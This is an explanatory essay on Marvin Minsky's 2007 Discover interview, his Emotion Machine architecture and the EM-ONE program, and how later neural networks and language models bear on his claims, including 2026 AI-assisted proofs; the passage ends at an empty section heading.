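# Marvin Minsky's 2007 Discover interview on why AI had stalled and how to build a thinking machine

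## What Minsky said in the interview

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). In 1951, as a graduate student at Princeton, he and the physics student Dean Edmonds built one of the first neural networks, a system of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with training. Their machine had about 40 artificial synapses and 300 vacuum tubes, and it learned to guide a simulated rat through a maze. Minsky helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which is usually considered the start of the field. According to NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he cofounded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as a large collection of specialised processes, none of them intelligent alone. *The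 Emotion Machine* (2006) extends this theory.

He also co-wrote the most famous critique of neural networks, *Perceptrons* (1969), with his MIT colleague Seymour Papert. The book studies a simple kind of network called the perceptron. In its most basic form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Such a perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", which requires a yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold could not be negative, because the output must be no when both inputs are off. But two weights that each exceed such a threshold also exceed it together, so the perceptron would wrongly output yes when both inputs are on.

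Minsky and Papert proved more generally that a network with a layer of units between the image and the output can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one of those units is connected to every point. Because only the number of lit points matters, they could average the network's weighted sum over all rearrangements of the points, which leaves a polynomial in that number. For an image of n points, the polynomial has to change sign at each step from 0 to n, so its degree is at least n. The degree cannot exceed the largest number of points connected to any single unit.

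A Lehigh University library note on the book *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* credits it with making neural networks unpopular for a time. Minsky and Papert instead blamed the lack of a better learning rule. In the expanded 1988 edition, they went beyond what their theorems proved and predicted that any machine built on one uniform principle would fail to scale up, because large problems break down into small ones that each need their own method. Minsky was still making that argument in 2007.

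### Why he thought the field had stalled

Kruglinski (2007) interviewed Minsky for the American science magazine Discover, which published the conversation as *Discover Interview* on 13 January 2007. She said many people thought AI had gone bust in the 1980s after failing to deliver on its early promise. Minsky disagreed, saying that the field "ran out of high-level thinkers" and that everyone left in it was pushing one of four methods.

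A logical deduction system stores facts as symbols and applies explicit rules to them. Given that it is raining and that rain makes people wet, the program concludes that someone standing outside will get wet. Statistical inference uses past data to estimate how probable each possible answer is, then selects the most likely one. A neural network adjusts its connection strengths until its outputs fit a set of training examples, without anyone writing the rules by hand. A genetic algorithm, modeled on evolution, keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly scores them, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. These categories overlap, since a neural network can output probabilities, and Minsky treated them that way.

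Minsky objected that all four are "fairly simple". A system built on any one of them will do certain things and fail at others, and when it fails it has nothing else to try. A person, he said, can think about a problem in words, logic, diagrams or pictures, and quickly changes methods when one gets nowhere. He called each method a way to think, and he wanted to build a machine that would recognise what type of problem it faced and switch on a suitable one.

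He had been saying this for years. The science journalist John Horgan spent an afternoon with him for a 1993 profile. Horgan's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* reports Minsky's diagnosis that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", a wish to reduce the mind to a few simple formulae. Minsky's example then was a broken television. The owner first treats it as a physical problem and checks the cord and the settings. If that fails, he turns it into the social problem of finding a quick, cheap repairman.

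In 2007 Minsky estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people were working on neural networks, 40,000 to 50,000 on statistical predictors, and several thousand more on getting logic systems to do commonsense thinking. He said only "three or four people" were working on reasoning by analogy, which means solving a problem by finding a similar past case and adapting it. He believed people solve most of their problems this way. He cited no survey for these figures, so they are best read as a guide to proportions, though the last one seems to count only the researchers he rated highly.

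Minsky said the history of AI had been "a sort of backwards evolution". Machines managed the things people find hard before the things people find easy. In 1961 his student James Slagle wrote a program that solved integration problems from freshman calculus, and programs that proved theorems and played chess also came early. But researchers failed to write a program that could answer questions about the stories in a first-grade reader. A history of the field in American Heritage places that failure in the 1970s, when no one could get a computer to follow a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old could, and adds that researchers responded by narrowing their goals to areas such as vision or expert systems.

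Minsky thought the programs lacked commonsense knowledge, the everyday facts and expectations that nearly everyone has. He credited Douglas Lenat, a researcher in Texas, with collecting and carefully classifying a couple of million such facts since 1984, like "People live in houses". But he thought the collection still lacked answers to questions a three-year-old would ask, such as why somebody would want to stay dry in the rain. A computer given the fact that people dislike getting wet will have trouble with the fact that they take showers. Minsky and his colleagues were trying to collect answers to such questions, and he expected progress "pretty soon" if they could get funding.

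Minsky was more critical of neuroscience than of AI. He did not consider neuroscience serious, because he thought most neuroscientists tested one small theory at a time with no rival theory to compare it against.

### Six claims that can be checked

Much of the interview is opinion about people and fields. Six of Minsky's statements are specific enough to check against events, though some are much more specific than others.

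1. The four methods make little progress because each is simple. This joins an observation about 2007 to an explanation of it, and the observation could be right while the explanation is wrong. A method might also stall for want of data or computing power, and recover when these arrive without becoming any less simple.

2. A neural network cannot do logical reasoning. Minsky's reason was that a network may calculate probabilities but "can't understand what those numbers really mean". This is a different argument from the one in *Perceptrons*, and a much looser one. He knew that networks of simple units can compute any logical function, and in a 1967 textbook he had designed small theoretical computers out of them. So he presumably meant networks that learn from examples. Even then the step from "does not understand" to "cannot reason" needs support that he did not supply. A pocket calculator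 has no idea what a number is, and it adds correctly. Whether a trained network gets logic problems right is something a test can settle. Whether it understands them is a harder question.

3. No machine can answer questions about first-grade stories. Minsky said this of "today", meaning 2007, and it is the easiest of the six to test: choose a reader, write the questions, mark the answers.

4. Common sense needs perhaps 50 million items and a way of finding the 5 or 10 that matter. On that figure Lenat had about a twenty-fifth of the material after more than two decades. Storage was the lesser difficulty, though. The search has to pick out roughly one item in every five to ten million, and Minsky described the system that does this in people as "unknown". He offered the 50 million with a "maybe".

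5. Nobody has built a system that has or acquires knowledge about thinking itself, and so gets better at solving problems over time. One counterexample would refute this. The trouble lies in agreeing on what counts as knowledge about thinking, as opposed to a program that merely improves with practice.

6. With five good programmers he could build his machine in three to five years. That comes to between 15 and 25 years of one person's work, a small project by any standard. He was speaking of the design in *The Emotion Machine*, a program able to switch among the kinds of thinking the book describes. He did not promise that this program would be as clever as a person when the five years were up.

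### The 79 percent remark

Minsky said that a theory of something as complicated as the mind can only be tested by simulating it. He complained that researchers often don't report what their simulations failed to do, and announce only, for example, that a machine recognises handwritten characters "with a reliability of 79 percent".

Minsky's figure of 79 percent is far too low for single characters. In 2006, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.39 percent on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*. They used a neural network with several layers and added 550,000 artificially distorted copies of the digits to its training set. Without those copies, the error rate was 0.6 percent. The 0.39 percent was the lowest published error rate at the time, slightly below an earlier result of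 0.40 percent. A recogniser with 79 percent accuracy would make more than fifty times as many mistakes.

Handwritten letters are harder to recognise than digits. *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition*, a 2008 manuscript by Graves, Liwicki and colleagues, gives typical error rates of 3 percent for digits and about 10 percent for lower-case letters on another standard collection, citing systems published between 2000 and 2004.

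Whole sentences in free handwriting were harder, because the program has to work out where one letter stops and the next begins. Here Minsky's number is about right, or even a little generous. *Offline Grammar-Based Recognition of Handwritten Sentences*, published by Zimmermann, Chappelier and Bunke in May 2006, describes a recogniser that relies almost entirely on statistical inference. It looks for the sentence that maximises the probability of the ink on the page given that sentence, multiplied by the probability of the sentence occurring in English. When the program had already seen the writers' handwriting and every word was guaranteed to be in its dictionary, adding a third score for grammar raised word accuracy from 74.7 to 75.6 percent. On unfamiliar writers, with the dictionary but no information about how English words follow one another, accuracy was 49.1 percent, and grammar alone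 raised it to 54.4 percent.

Those last figures give Minsky some support, since the recogniser did better when it used a second kind of knowledge. His charge of concealment fits less well, because Zimmermann and colleagues counted wrong, missing and extra words against their score and conceded that their gains were "not very impressive at first glance". His complaint is fair in one respect, since a percentage of this kind doesn't show why the errors happened.

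The claim that neural networks were making little progress looks weaker, at least for this task. In 2007 Liwicki, Graves and colleagues used one to read notes from a whiteboard, and it got 74.0 percent of the words right, against 65.4 percent for an earlier statistical system. A year later Graves and colleagues reported 79.7 percent on whiteboard writing, against 65.0 percent for a system of the older type. They also explained at length why they thought the older method failed. One reason they gave was that it assumes each piece of ink depends only on the program's current state, so it makes poor use of the letters on either side. Minsky said researchers often failed to give this kind of account. This is still progress on a single narrow skill, and he could have answered that a program that only reads handwriting supported his point.

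### Robots and the goal

In the 2007 interview, Minsky called for robots. He told Discover that the birth rate was falling, there would be many old people, and someone would have to do their housework, look after things and grow the vegetables. "So we need smart robots," he said. Summaries of the interview sometimes list robotics among the things he faulted, but his attack on robot research, which Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) describes, goes back to a speech that Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* covered on 13 May 2003.

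Minsky wanted machines to do more than help around the house. He saw no point in making "just another person", and thought that anyone who could build a machine as smart as a human could probably build a much smarter one, such as a better physicist or mathematician that could work on problems people cannot solve. He estimated that programming his own design would take three to five years, but gave no date for a machine smarter than people.

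## Minsky's plan and the attempts to build it

Minsky wanted to work with five programmers to build a machine that had many methods of solving problems and some knowledge of when to use each one, because he thought no single method could cover the variety of problems people face. In 2010 he told NOVA that researchers should look for "20 or 30 ways" of solving different kinds of problems, and for a "higher administrative device" that identifies the kind of problem and chooses a method. He conceded that people who each pursued one method were at least improving it, and that someone might later combine the results.

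Minsky had sketched how to choose among methods in *Future of AI Technology* (1992). His causal diversity matrix sorts problems by how many causes they have and how large an effect each cause has. Push Singh, Minsky's doctoral student at MIT, explained the matrix in his thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005). Statistics and neural networks suit problems with many causes that each have a small effect. For example, a program can tell whether part of an image shows skin or cloud by adding up the evidence from all the pixels, none of which matters much by itself. Logic suits problems with few causes and large effects. Changing one bit of a computer program can change everything it does, so checking the program requires exact deduction.

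Reasoning by analogy sits in the middle of the matrix. Singh thought much of everyday social reasoning might belong there, because it is too untidy for a small set of axioms and there may be too little data to train a statistical model. Problems with many causes and large effects are intractable, and the only advice in the matrix for these is to find a better representation.

Singh acknowledged that statistical methods had already spread into areas where rules used to be the norm, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. This is awkward for the argument because an administrator has less to do as one method covers more of the matrix.

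Minsky also had a practical reason for wanting an overall design. In a December 2007 talk, published as Minsky (2008), he said that AI had grown slowly because nobody could join two systems or add to someone else's. With a common architecture, other people could contribute new parts.

### Critics and selectors

In *Thinking*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) calls the design the critic-selector model. A critic is a process that detects one type of problem, such as a lack of progress. When it has enough evidence, it triggers a selector, which switches on a way to think. Each way to think is a particular set of active processes, with most others off. The machine continues in that way until another critic detects an obstacle and triggers another switch.

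The chapter gives some sample rules. If a problem is familiar, the machine should reason by analogy, and if it is unfamiliar, the machine should describe it in a new way. If the problem is still too difficult, the machine should divide it, and if it is too complex, the machine should try a simpler version. When nothing else works, it should ask a person for help.

Minsky listed 18 ways to think. Some are standard AI techniques, such as search, planning and logical deduction. Others come from ordinary life, such as taking notes, imagining what a more capable person would do, or giving up for a while. He admitted he had no systematic way to classify them. He also counted emotions as ways to think, which explains the title of his book, *The Emotion Machine*. He argued that anger switches off long-range planning and social diplomacy, which lets a person act faster.

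Several critics may fire at once. Minsky offered four policies for this: choose the critic with the highest priority, choose the most strongly aroused, choose the one with the most specific advice, or let them all compete in a kind of marketplace. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) suggested choosing the selector with the most critics in its favour. A more sophisticated version would train a learning program to record which critics and selectors had been most useful in each situation.

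Minsky expected simple policies to fail in complex cases, so he added higher-level critics that monitor the lower-level ones. The machine should describe the problem in more detail if too many critics fire, and more abstractly if too few do. After repeated failures, it should switch to a different set of critics. But higher-level critics can also fire together or choose badly, so having critics at every level doesn't settle how the top level should choose. The rest of the plan depends on how it does, and Minsky only listed options.

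Minsky was more definite about how the machine could improve. After solving a hard problem, a person should ask what delayed the solution and remember the strategy that shortened the search. In his model, the machine would do this by making a new critic that recognises the type of problem and connecting it to a selector for that strategy.

### The six layers

Singh arranged the critics in six layers. The lowest layer's critics respond to the outside world, and those in each higher layer respond to problems in the layers below.

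1. The reactive layer produces automatic responses to events.
2. The deliberative layer predicts, explains and plans.
3. The reflective layer monitors deliberation and looks for the source of its mistakes.
4. The self-reflective layer uses a model of the machine's own abilities, knowledge and limits.
5. The self-conscious layer compares the machine's abilities and goals with those of others.
6. The self-ideals layer also judges the machine against others, and Singh's overview diagram describes it in the same words as the self-conscious layer.

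Minsky was not firm about having six levels. His draft chapter splits reactions into innate and learned ones, and he said in his 2007 talk that the distinction between reflective and self-reflective thinking was probably unnecessary. The important division is between thinking about the world and thinking about one's own thinking. When a plan fails, a deliberative critic might suggest swapping two steps. A reflective critic might detect that the machine has tried the same thing several times, and identify the process that keeps choosing it as the problem.

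### Two robots build a table

EM-ONE was the first implementation of the Emotion Machine architecture. It controls two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, in a world of sticks and boards with realistic physics. Its knowledge of this world consists of short stories in a formal notation. In one, a robot attaches a stick to a board, and the stick is then attached. Its critics solve problems by finding a story that matches the current situation and copying what happened in it.

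Green's goal is to have a table, and a board with two legs already stands nearby. No story covers how to get "a table", so a critic uses a story that equates a table with four sticks attached to a board. A reactive critic then finds a story about attaching a stick and proposes doing the same. Before Green acts, deliberative critics predict the consequences. The program rejects one prediction, that Pink will pull the leg off again, because Pink is too far away.

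Green tries to attach the leg and fails because there is no room for it under the board. A reflective critic searches the record of Green's earlier reasoning and finds that the library already held a story about needing enough space, which Green had not used. The critic changes the prediction procedure to check this condition from then on. Green now finds nothing it can do alone that would work, so it forms a plan in which Pink lifts the board, and calls for help.

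Pink turns round and finds Green holding a stick beside a half-built table. Green could equally well be putting the table together or taking it apart. Pink's program happens to pick the second explanation, so Pink starts to remove a leg, and Green says "No!"

Another reflective critic then traces the misunderstanding to Green's plan, which assumed that Pink would work out the goal. Pink had not been watching when Green first tried to attach the leg. The critic adds a check to Green's procedure for judging guesses about motives, and a second critic has Green repeat the attempt while Pink watches, to make the goal clear. Pink revises its explanation and lifts the board, and Green attaches the third leg.

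The example shows what Minsky meant by thinking about thinking. Green finds the faulty step in its reasoning and changes the procedure that produced it, rather than just trying again.

### What EM-ONE left out

Singh openly acknowledged the demonstration's limits. He built only the lower three layers. He wrote the scenario first, then wrote critics and stories by hand to make the robots act it out. Each of the ten scenes ran as a separate program, and Singh typed in each starting state and passed the chosen actions to the simulator himself. Many of the critics worked in several scenes, which is some evidence of generality, but the robots never faced a problem he had not prepared them for.

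The matching was also exact. A critic written to match two relations between a pair of objects would miss a similar situation with only one, so Singh often had to write a family of nearly identical critics. The program could not draw partial analogies, in which some features match and others don't, and determine whether the differences mattered. That is a serious gap in a project of Minsky's, since he believed people solve most of their problems by analogy.

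EM-ONE did not test the central idea of the plan either. Its top-level critics could choose whether to react, deliberate or reflect, but almost all the reasoning below them worked by matching stories. Singh hoped that later versions would choose among statistical inference, theorem proving and neural networks. His thesis proposal also described a feature that would keep several representations of a problem up to date at once, but he left it out of EM-ONE. With this feature, the machine would have represented a planned route past a talkative robot, for example, both as a path on a map and as a likely delay. It could then have changed methods without starting again.

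Singh left performance tests to future work, so nobody yet knew whether the architecture solved problems better than a simpler program. He suggested running the program with only its reactive layer, then adding deliberation and reflection to find out how much each helped. He also suggested a graded set of everyday problems. In the easiest, a person climbs a ladder to fetch a box. In harder ones, the ladder is in the wrong place, or the person has to explain why a ladder with loose rungs is unsafe.

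Erik Mueller's story-understanding program ThoughtTreasure already gave some reason to worry about larger versions of EM-ONE. It used many representations and methods of inference, with about 100,000 items of commonsense knowledge, and Singh reported that it eventually became too difficult to understand and improve. Singh thought reflective critics might help by finding faults in such a program, or at least by helping its programmers find them. EM-ONE was too small to show whether he was right.

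### Earlier programs that reasoned about reasoning

EM-ONE was small, but it held knowledge about how deliberation goes wrong, and it changed its own procedures after a mistake. It counts against Minsky's claim in 2007 that nobody had built a system that had or acquired knowledge about thinking and so got better at solving problems. Minsky had supervised Singh's thesis on EM-ONE.

It had predecessors. Singh described HACKER, a 1973 program by Gerald Sussman that adapted old solutions to new problems and debugged the adapted solutions with a library of critics. In the 1990s Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram developed Meta-AQUA, which explained events in stories. When an explanation proved wrong, it used a model of its own reasoning to diagnose the failure and then revised its background knowledge. ROBBIE, a planning program from the same decade, detected when it had recalled an unsuitable past case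 and changed how it indexed its memory.

All of these programs worked in narrow areas, so Minsky's claim was too strong as he worded it. He may have meant that nobody had built a general problem solver with these abilities, and none of these programs was one.

### Collecting common sense

A larger EM-ONE would have needed far more knowledge than one student could write down. Singh estimated that even the world of sticks and boards required many thousands of items of knowledge. He had already tried collecting knowledge from the public through his website, Open Mind Common Sense. More than 15,000 volunteers had contributed about 750,000 items by 2005.

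Volunteers worked quickly but were not trained to write for a machine. They left out context, used the same word in different senses and stated things too generally. Singh proposed another set of critics to detect such faults. The collection later became a main source for ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases joined by everyday relations. Other researchers used ConceptNet in their own programs.

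Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project in Texas, took the opposite approach. Its staff wrote facts and rules in a precise formal language, and by 2005 it contained more than two million of them. Singh admired Cyc and considered using its vocabulary for EM-ONE, but chose a simpler one that newcomers could learn faster. He also preferred stories to general rules, because commonsense rules nearly always have exceptions and a story includes its own context.

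Being precise was also difficult. Singh retold a story about specialists who argued over whether a painting on the wall was "in" the room, and then argued even harder about the paint on the wall. He also pointed out that Cyc had some knowledge about how minds work but did not use it to find faults in its own reasoning. Lenat continued to work on Cyc until his death in 2023.

In 2005 the two collections together held about 2.75 million items, 5 to 6 percent of the number Minsky later suggested was needed. Neither included a way to find the few that matter.

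### After Singh

Singh died in 2006. In a talk the following year, Minsky called him a brilliant student and said that no one with the same abilities had replaced him.

Bo Morgan, who had built much of the simulated world for EM-ONE, continued the work. *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (Morgan, 2013) describes a program that plans how to build things from blocks. The program keeps a record of every process it runs, including those that examine the records. When a plan fails, it can trace the failure to the reasoning that produced the plan. It learns the effects of moving blocks and which of its ways of planning work.

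The four layers Morgan implemented cover roughly the same ground as Singh's three, because he divided reactions into built-in and learned ones. He went further than Singh by adding a fifth layer that plans how to control the reflective one. He mainly evaluated computing performance, such as how long the program takes to interpret a plan and how much faster it runs on several processors. He left self-reflective thinking, self-conscious thinking and understanding stories to future work.

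Minsky did get a larger project in 2009, when MIT launched the Mind Machine Project with an initial $5 million grant and a five-year timetable. According to MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, Newton Howard led about two dozen professors, researchers, students and postdocs, with funding from the Make a Mind Company. Neil Gershenfeld, one of the project's leaders, said AI had lacked "a system that can solve problems in many ways", a complaint Minsky shared. Minsky proposed testing whether the machine could understand a simple children's book well enough to retell the story or ask sensible questions about it.

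The project differed from the team Minsky had asked for in 2007, so even a clear success or failure would have been weak evidence of how long five programmers needed to build the Emotion Machine. Its members also wanted to redesign computer programming on physical principles and to build a device that would prompt people with Alzheimer's disease, for instance with the name of someone who had just come in. The initial grant comes to roughly 40,000 dollars per member per year, too little to employ two dozen people full time. By July 2011, when Robohub's *The Mind Machine Project with Newton Howard* (2011) interviewed its director, the programme covered mind, memory, body and "Brain/Intent". Morgan thanked the project's members in his thesis, but his program built structures out of blocks and did not read children's books.

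### Minsky's time estimates

In August 2003 Minsky estimated that the work would take ten people five or ten years, or 50 to 100 person-years. In the interview that Discover published in January 2007, his estimate was five good programmers working for three to five years, or 15 to 25 person-years. If he had the same machine in mind both times, he had cut his estimate to between a quarter and a third of the earlier one in less than four years. EM-ONE appeared between the two estimates and may have encouraged him, although it had not shown that the design would work on a larger scale.

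Minsky gave his next estimate on 10 December 2007, eleven months after the Discover interview appeared. He hoped that within five or six years he would have a working prototype that could do some of the things a four-year-old does. This was longer than his January estimate, but it was the first of the three in which he said how capable the machine would be. He didn't say how large the team would be. He warned that the first two or three hundred versions of a smart machine would be full of bugs, and that large programs take years to fix.

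Minsky still had no funding for the project in December 2007, and said he might have to threaten to write the program himself. There is no sign that five programmers ever spent three years on the full six-layer design. The parts built in the two doctoral projects worked in small simulated worlds, but this doesn't show how long the rest would have taken or whether a finished machine would have had common sense.

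## The case for learning from data and what neural networks came to do

While Minsky looked for money and programmers, most researchers kept improving the methods he had dismissed. Some had already answered him in May 2003, when the online news service Wired News asked for their views after he told a Boston University audience that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Baard's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* quotes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who called the remarks "surprising and disappointing". Russell said that work on learning, vision, robotics and reasoning had made tremendous progress. By then programs could detect credit-card fraud by learning from earlier transactions.

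Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, said his colleagues were building systems that "detect very subtle patterns in huge amounts of data". He considered it an open question which research strategy would lead from such systems to an integrated, autonomous agent. Minsky wanted the same agent. A fraud detector is real progress, but Minsky complained that such systems do only one thing.

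Minsky also complained that the builders of expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's knowledge of one subject, had to start again for each new kind of problem. Learning from data partly answers that objection, because the builder can reuse the same program with different examples.

### A simple method and a complicated world

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), made a stronger case for learning from data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that problems involving people, such as understanding language, have no neat formula like F = ma. Minsky had said much the same when he accused the field of physics envy. But he wanted to write down many methods and a great deal of knowledge, while the Google researchers wanted programs to learn from the untidy, unlabelled text that people produce anyway.

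Researchers had once been excited to have the Brown Corpus, a collection of one million English words. In 2006, the year before Minsky's interview appeared, Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages, according to Halevy and colleagues. The text included spelling mistakes and broken sentences.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, turned the argument into a general rule (Sutton, 2019). He wrote that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like one of the only ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years the general method overtakes the hand-built one.

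Sutton also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concluded that designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. Minsky could have accepted the premise, but he disagreed with the conclusion because he thought a system built on one simple method would be too simple to think. Yet a simple learning rule that fits on a page can produce a complex network, with hundreds of billions of adjusted connection strengths.

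Sutton's rule generalises from past cases, so it doesn't prove that learning will do better in the next one, and people still choose the network's design, data and goals. But the rule does show that being "fairly simple" was a poor reason to expect a method to stall.

### From deep networks to language models

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was already reviving when Minsky spoke. A network learns by measuring the error in its output and passing corrections back through its layers. In networks with many layers, the corrections tended to fade before they reached the earliest layers. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way around this problem. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, so that each layer learned to model the output of the one below. Then they adjusted the whole network together.

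The larger change came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to recognise photographs from 1,000 categories. Their network learned from about 1.2 million labelled pictures. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They used a learning rule from the 1980s with far more data, fast graphics processors and some improvements to the network, and did not need the layer-by-layer stage of 2006. In image recognition, at least, a shortage of data and computing power explains much of the stall that Minsky blamed on simplicity.

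In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that can weigh all the earlier words when it predicts the next one. It became the basis of language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text and then usually to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers. Since 2024 companies have also sold reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

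### What a missing word can teach

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "It was raining, so she opened her umbrella." Given the words up to "her", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, "umbrella". The loss is 2.30 if that probability was 0.1 and 0.22 if it was 0.8. After each batch of text, the program shifts all the connection strengths slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

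People open doors, letters and laptops, so the model can favour "umbrella" only by using the word "raining". Google's counts from 2006 could not capture that link, because they covered sequences of up to five words and "raining, so she opened her umbrella" is six.

Other passages describe people stepping into showers, where they rarely open umbrellas. A model that treats all falling water alike will make worse predictions in one setting or the other. Minsky said this difference between rain and showers would confuse a computer. A model can learn that people like to stay dry in the rain without anyone writing it down, because millions of passages come from people who take it for granted. The model may still learn something cruder, such as that "rain" and "umbrella" often occur together, and a low loss on ordinary sentences won't show which it has learned.

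Singh suggested in his thesis that there might be too little data about everyday social life to train a statistical model. This is the premise that failed. People had been describing everyday life for centuries in novels, letters and, later, online forums, and all of this could serve as training data because predicting the next word needs no labels.

Singh came close to seeing this when he suggested, in the same thesis, that programs might learn how to think by reading stories, which describe mental activity as often as physical activity, and texts in which writers develop and reject arguments. He also warned that exact probabilistic reasoning over a general network of beliefs is NP-hard, as is finding good approximations, meaning that no known method for either stays fast as the network grows. Language models avoid this problem by computing only a distribution over the next word, with a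 limited amount of arithmetic, but nothing guarantees that their answers will be consistent with one another.

At 20 words each, Minsky's 50 million items of common sense would come to a billion words, a thousandth of the text behind Google's 2006 counts. That much text existed when he spoke, but he lacked a system for finding the 5 or 10 relevant items. A transformer does some of this when it weighs earlier words. It keeps no list of anecdotes, though, so nobody can count them to check his figure of 50 million.

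### Logical reasoning

Minsky said a neural network can't do logical reasoning. Mathematical proof is a severe test of such reasoning because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. A system that gets 99.9 percent of its steps right and never corrects itself has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 steps without an error. It needs either extraordinary accuracy or some way of finding its mistakes.

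On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, found the paper horribly written and its citations often irrelevant. She also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding answers so that a few random checks expose errors. Another result is a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. Aaronson says it uses a completely different approach.

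A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a smooth estimate by no more than roughly the square root of n. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's language model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

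The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the one proved in Alpöge's code. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof itself.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had posed in the 1970s about the permanent of a matrix, which is defined by changing all the minus signs in the determinant's formula to plus. Unlike the determinant, the permanent cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the matrix's size. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give slightly different lower bounds, and that Anthropic's is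 stronger.

OpenAI's October results are a cleaner test of Minsky's claim than the Riemann proof, because a person did part of the reasoning in that proof. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He worked on it for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI's results refute the claim as Minsky worded it. The networks did have help with checking from Lean, which is itself a logic system, but Lean only accepts or rejects steps that something else has to come up with.

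### What the probabilities mean

Minsky made the claim because he thought a network can't understand what its probabilities mean. Calibration is a weaker property than understanding, but it is easier to measure. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the events it gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent happen.

The loss used in training is lowest on average when the probability a model gives a word matches how often that word actually comes next. If "umbrella" is the next word in 70 percent of similar passages, a model that gives it 0.7, and gives 0.3 to everything else together, has an average loss of 0.61. An overconfident model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of at least 0.76.

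OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the effect on multiple-choice exam questions. Before the model was trained to follow instructions, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. After that training, which made the model more useful, the average gap was 7.4 points.

Calibration alone doesn't answer Minsky, since a table of past weather could give calibrated forecasts. Someone who understands a probability also acts on it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages minus 0.4, and the model should decline. A fair test of Minsky's point would therefore change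 the penalty and check whether the model changes when it answers, because a calibrated model could still fail to act on its probabilities.

### Stories, showers and string

Minsky said in 2007 that no machine could answer questions about first-grade stories, but that has long since ceased to be true. In 2017 researchers published RACE, a test with nearly 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. The best program then scored about 44 percent, and the researchers put the human ceiling at about 95 percent. In 2019 Google's ALBERT, a network trained to fill in missing text and then trained on the exams, scored 89.4 percent. The passages are much harder than first-grade stories, though choosing from four answers is easier than explaining an answer.

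The Winograd Schema Challenge was harder to pass by matching words. One of its questions says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on the challenge for years, reported that language models trained on such problems had scored above 90 percent, but they did not conclude that the models had common sense.

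One of Minsky's own tests was to explain why people want to stay dry in the rain but not in the shower. A current language model's answer will be that people choose to shower, undress first and have warm water and a towel, while rain soaks the clothes they have to keep wearing. His other test, the string test, required knowing that you can pull something with a string but not push it. He told NOVA in 2010 that no machine he had heard of could answer a question that depended on this. He explained that the string bends, so it doesn't transmit the force, and current models give the same explanation.

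Both answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Minsky's interviews are on the web and the models may have trained on them. Minsky also anticipated the objection. He said that if matching five keywords gives a program an 80 percent chance of being right, the program doesn't need to understand the question or the answer.

### Analogy on altered problems

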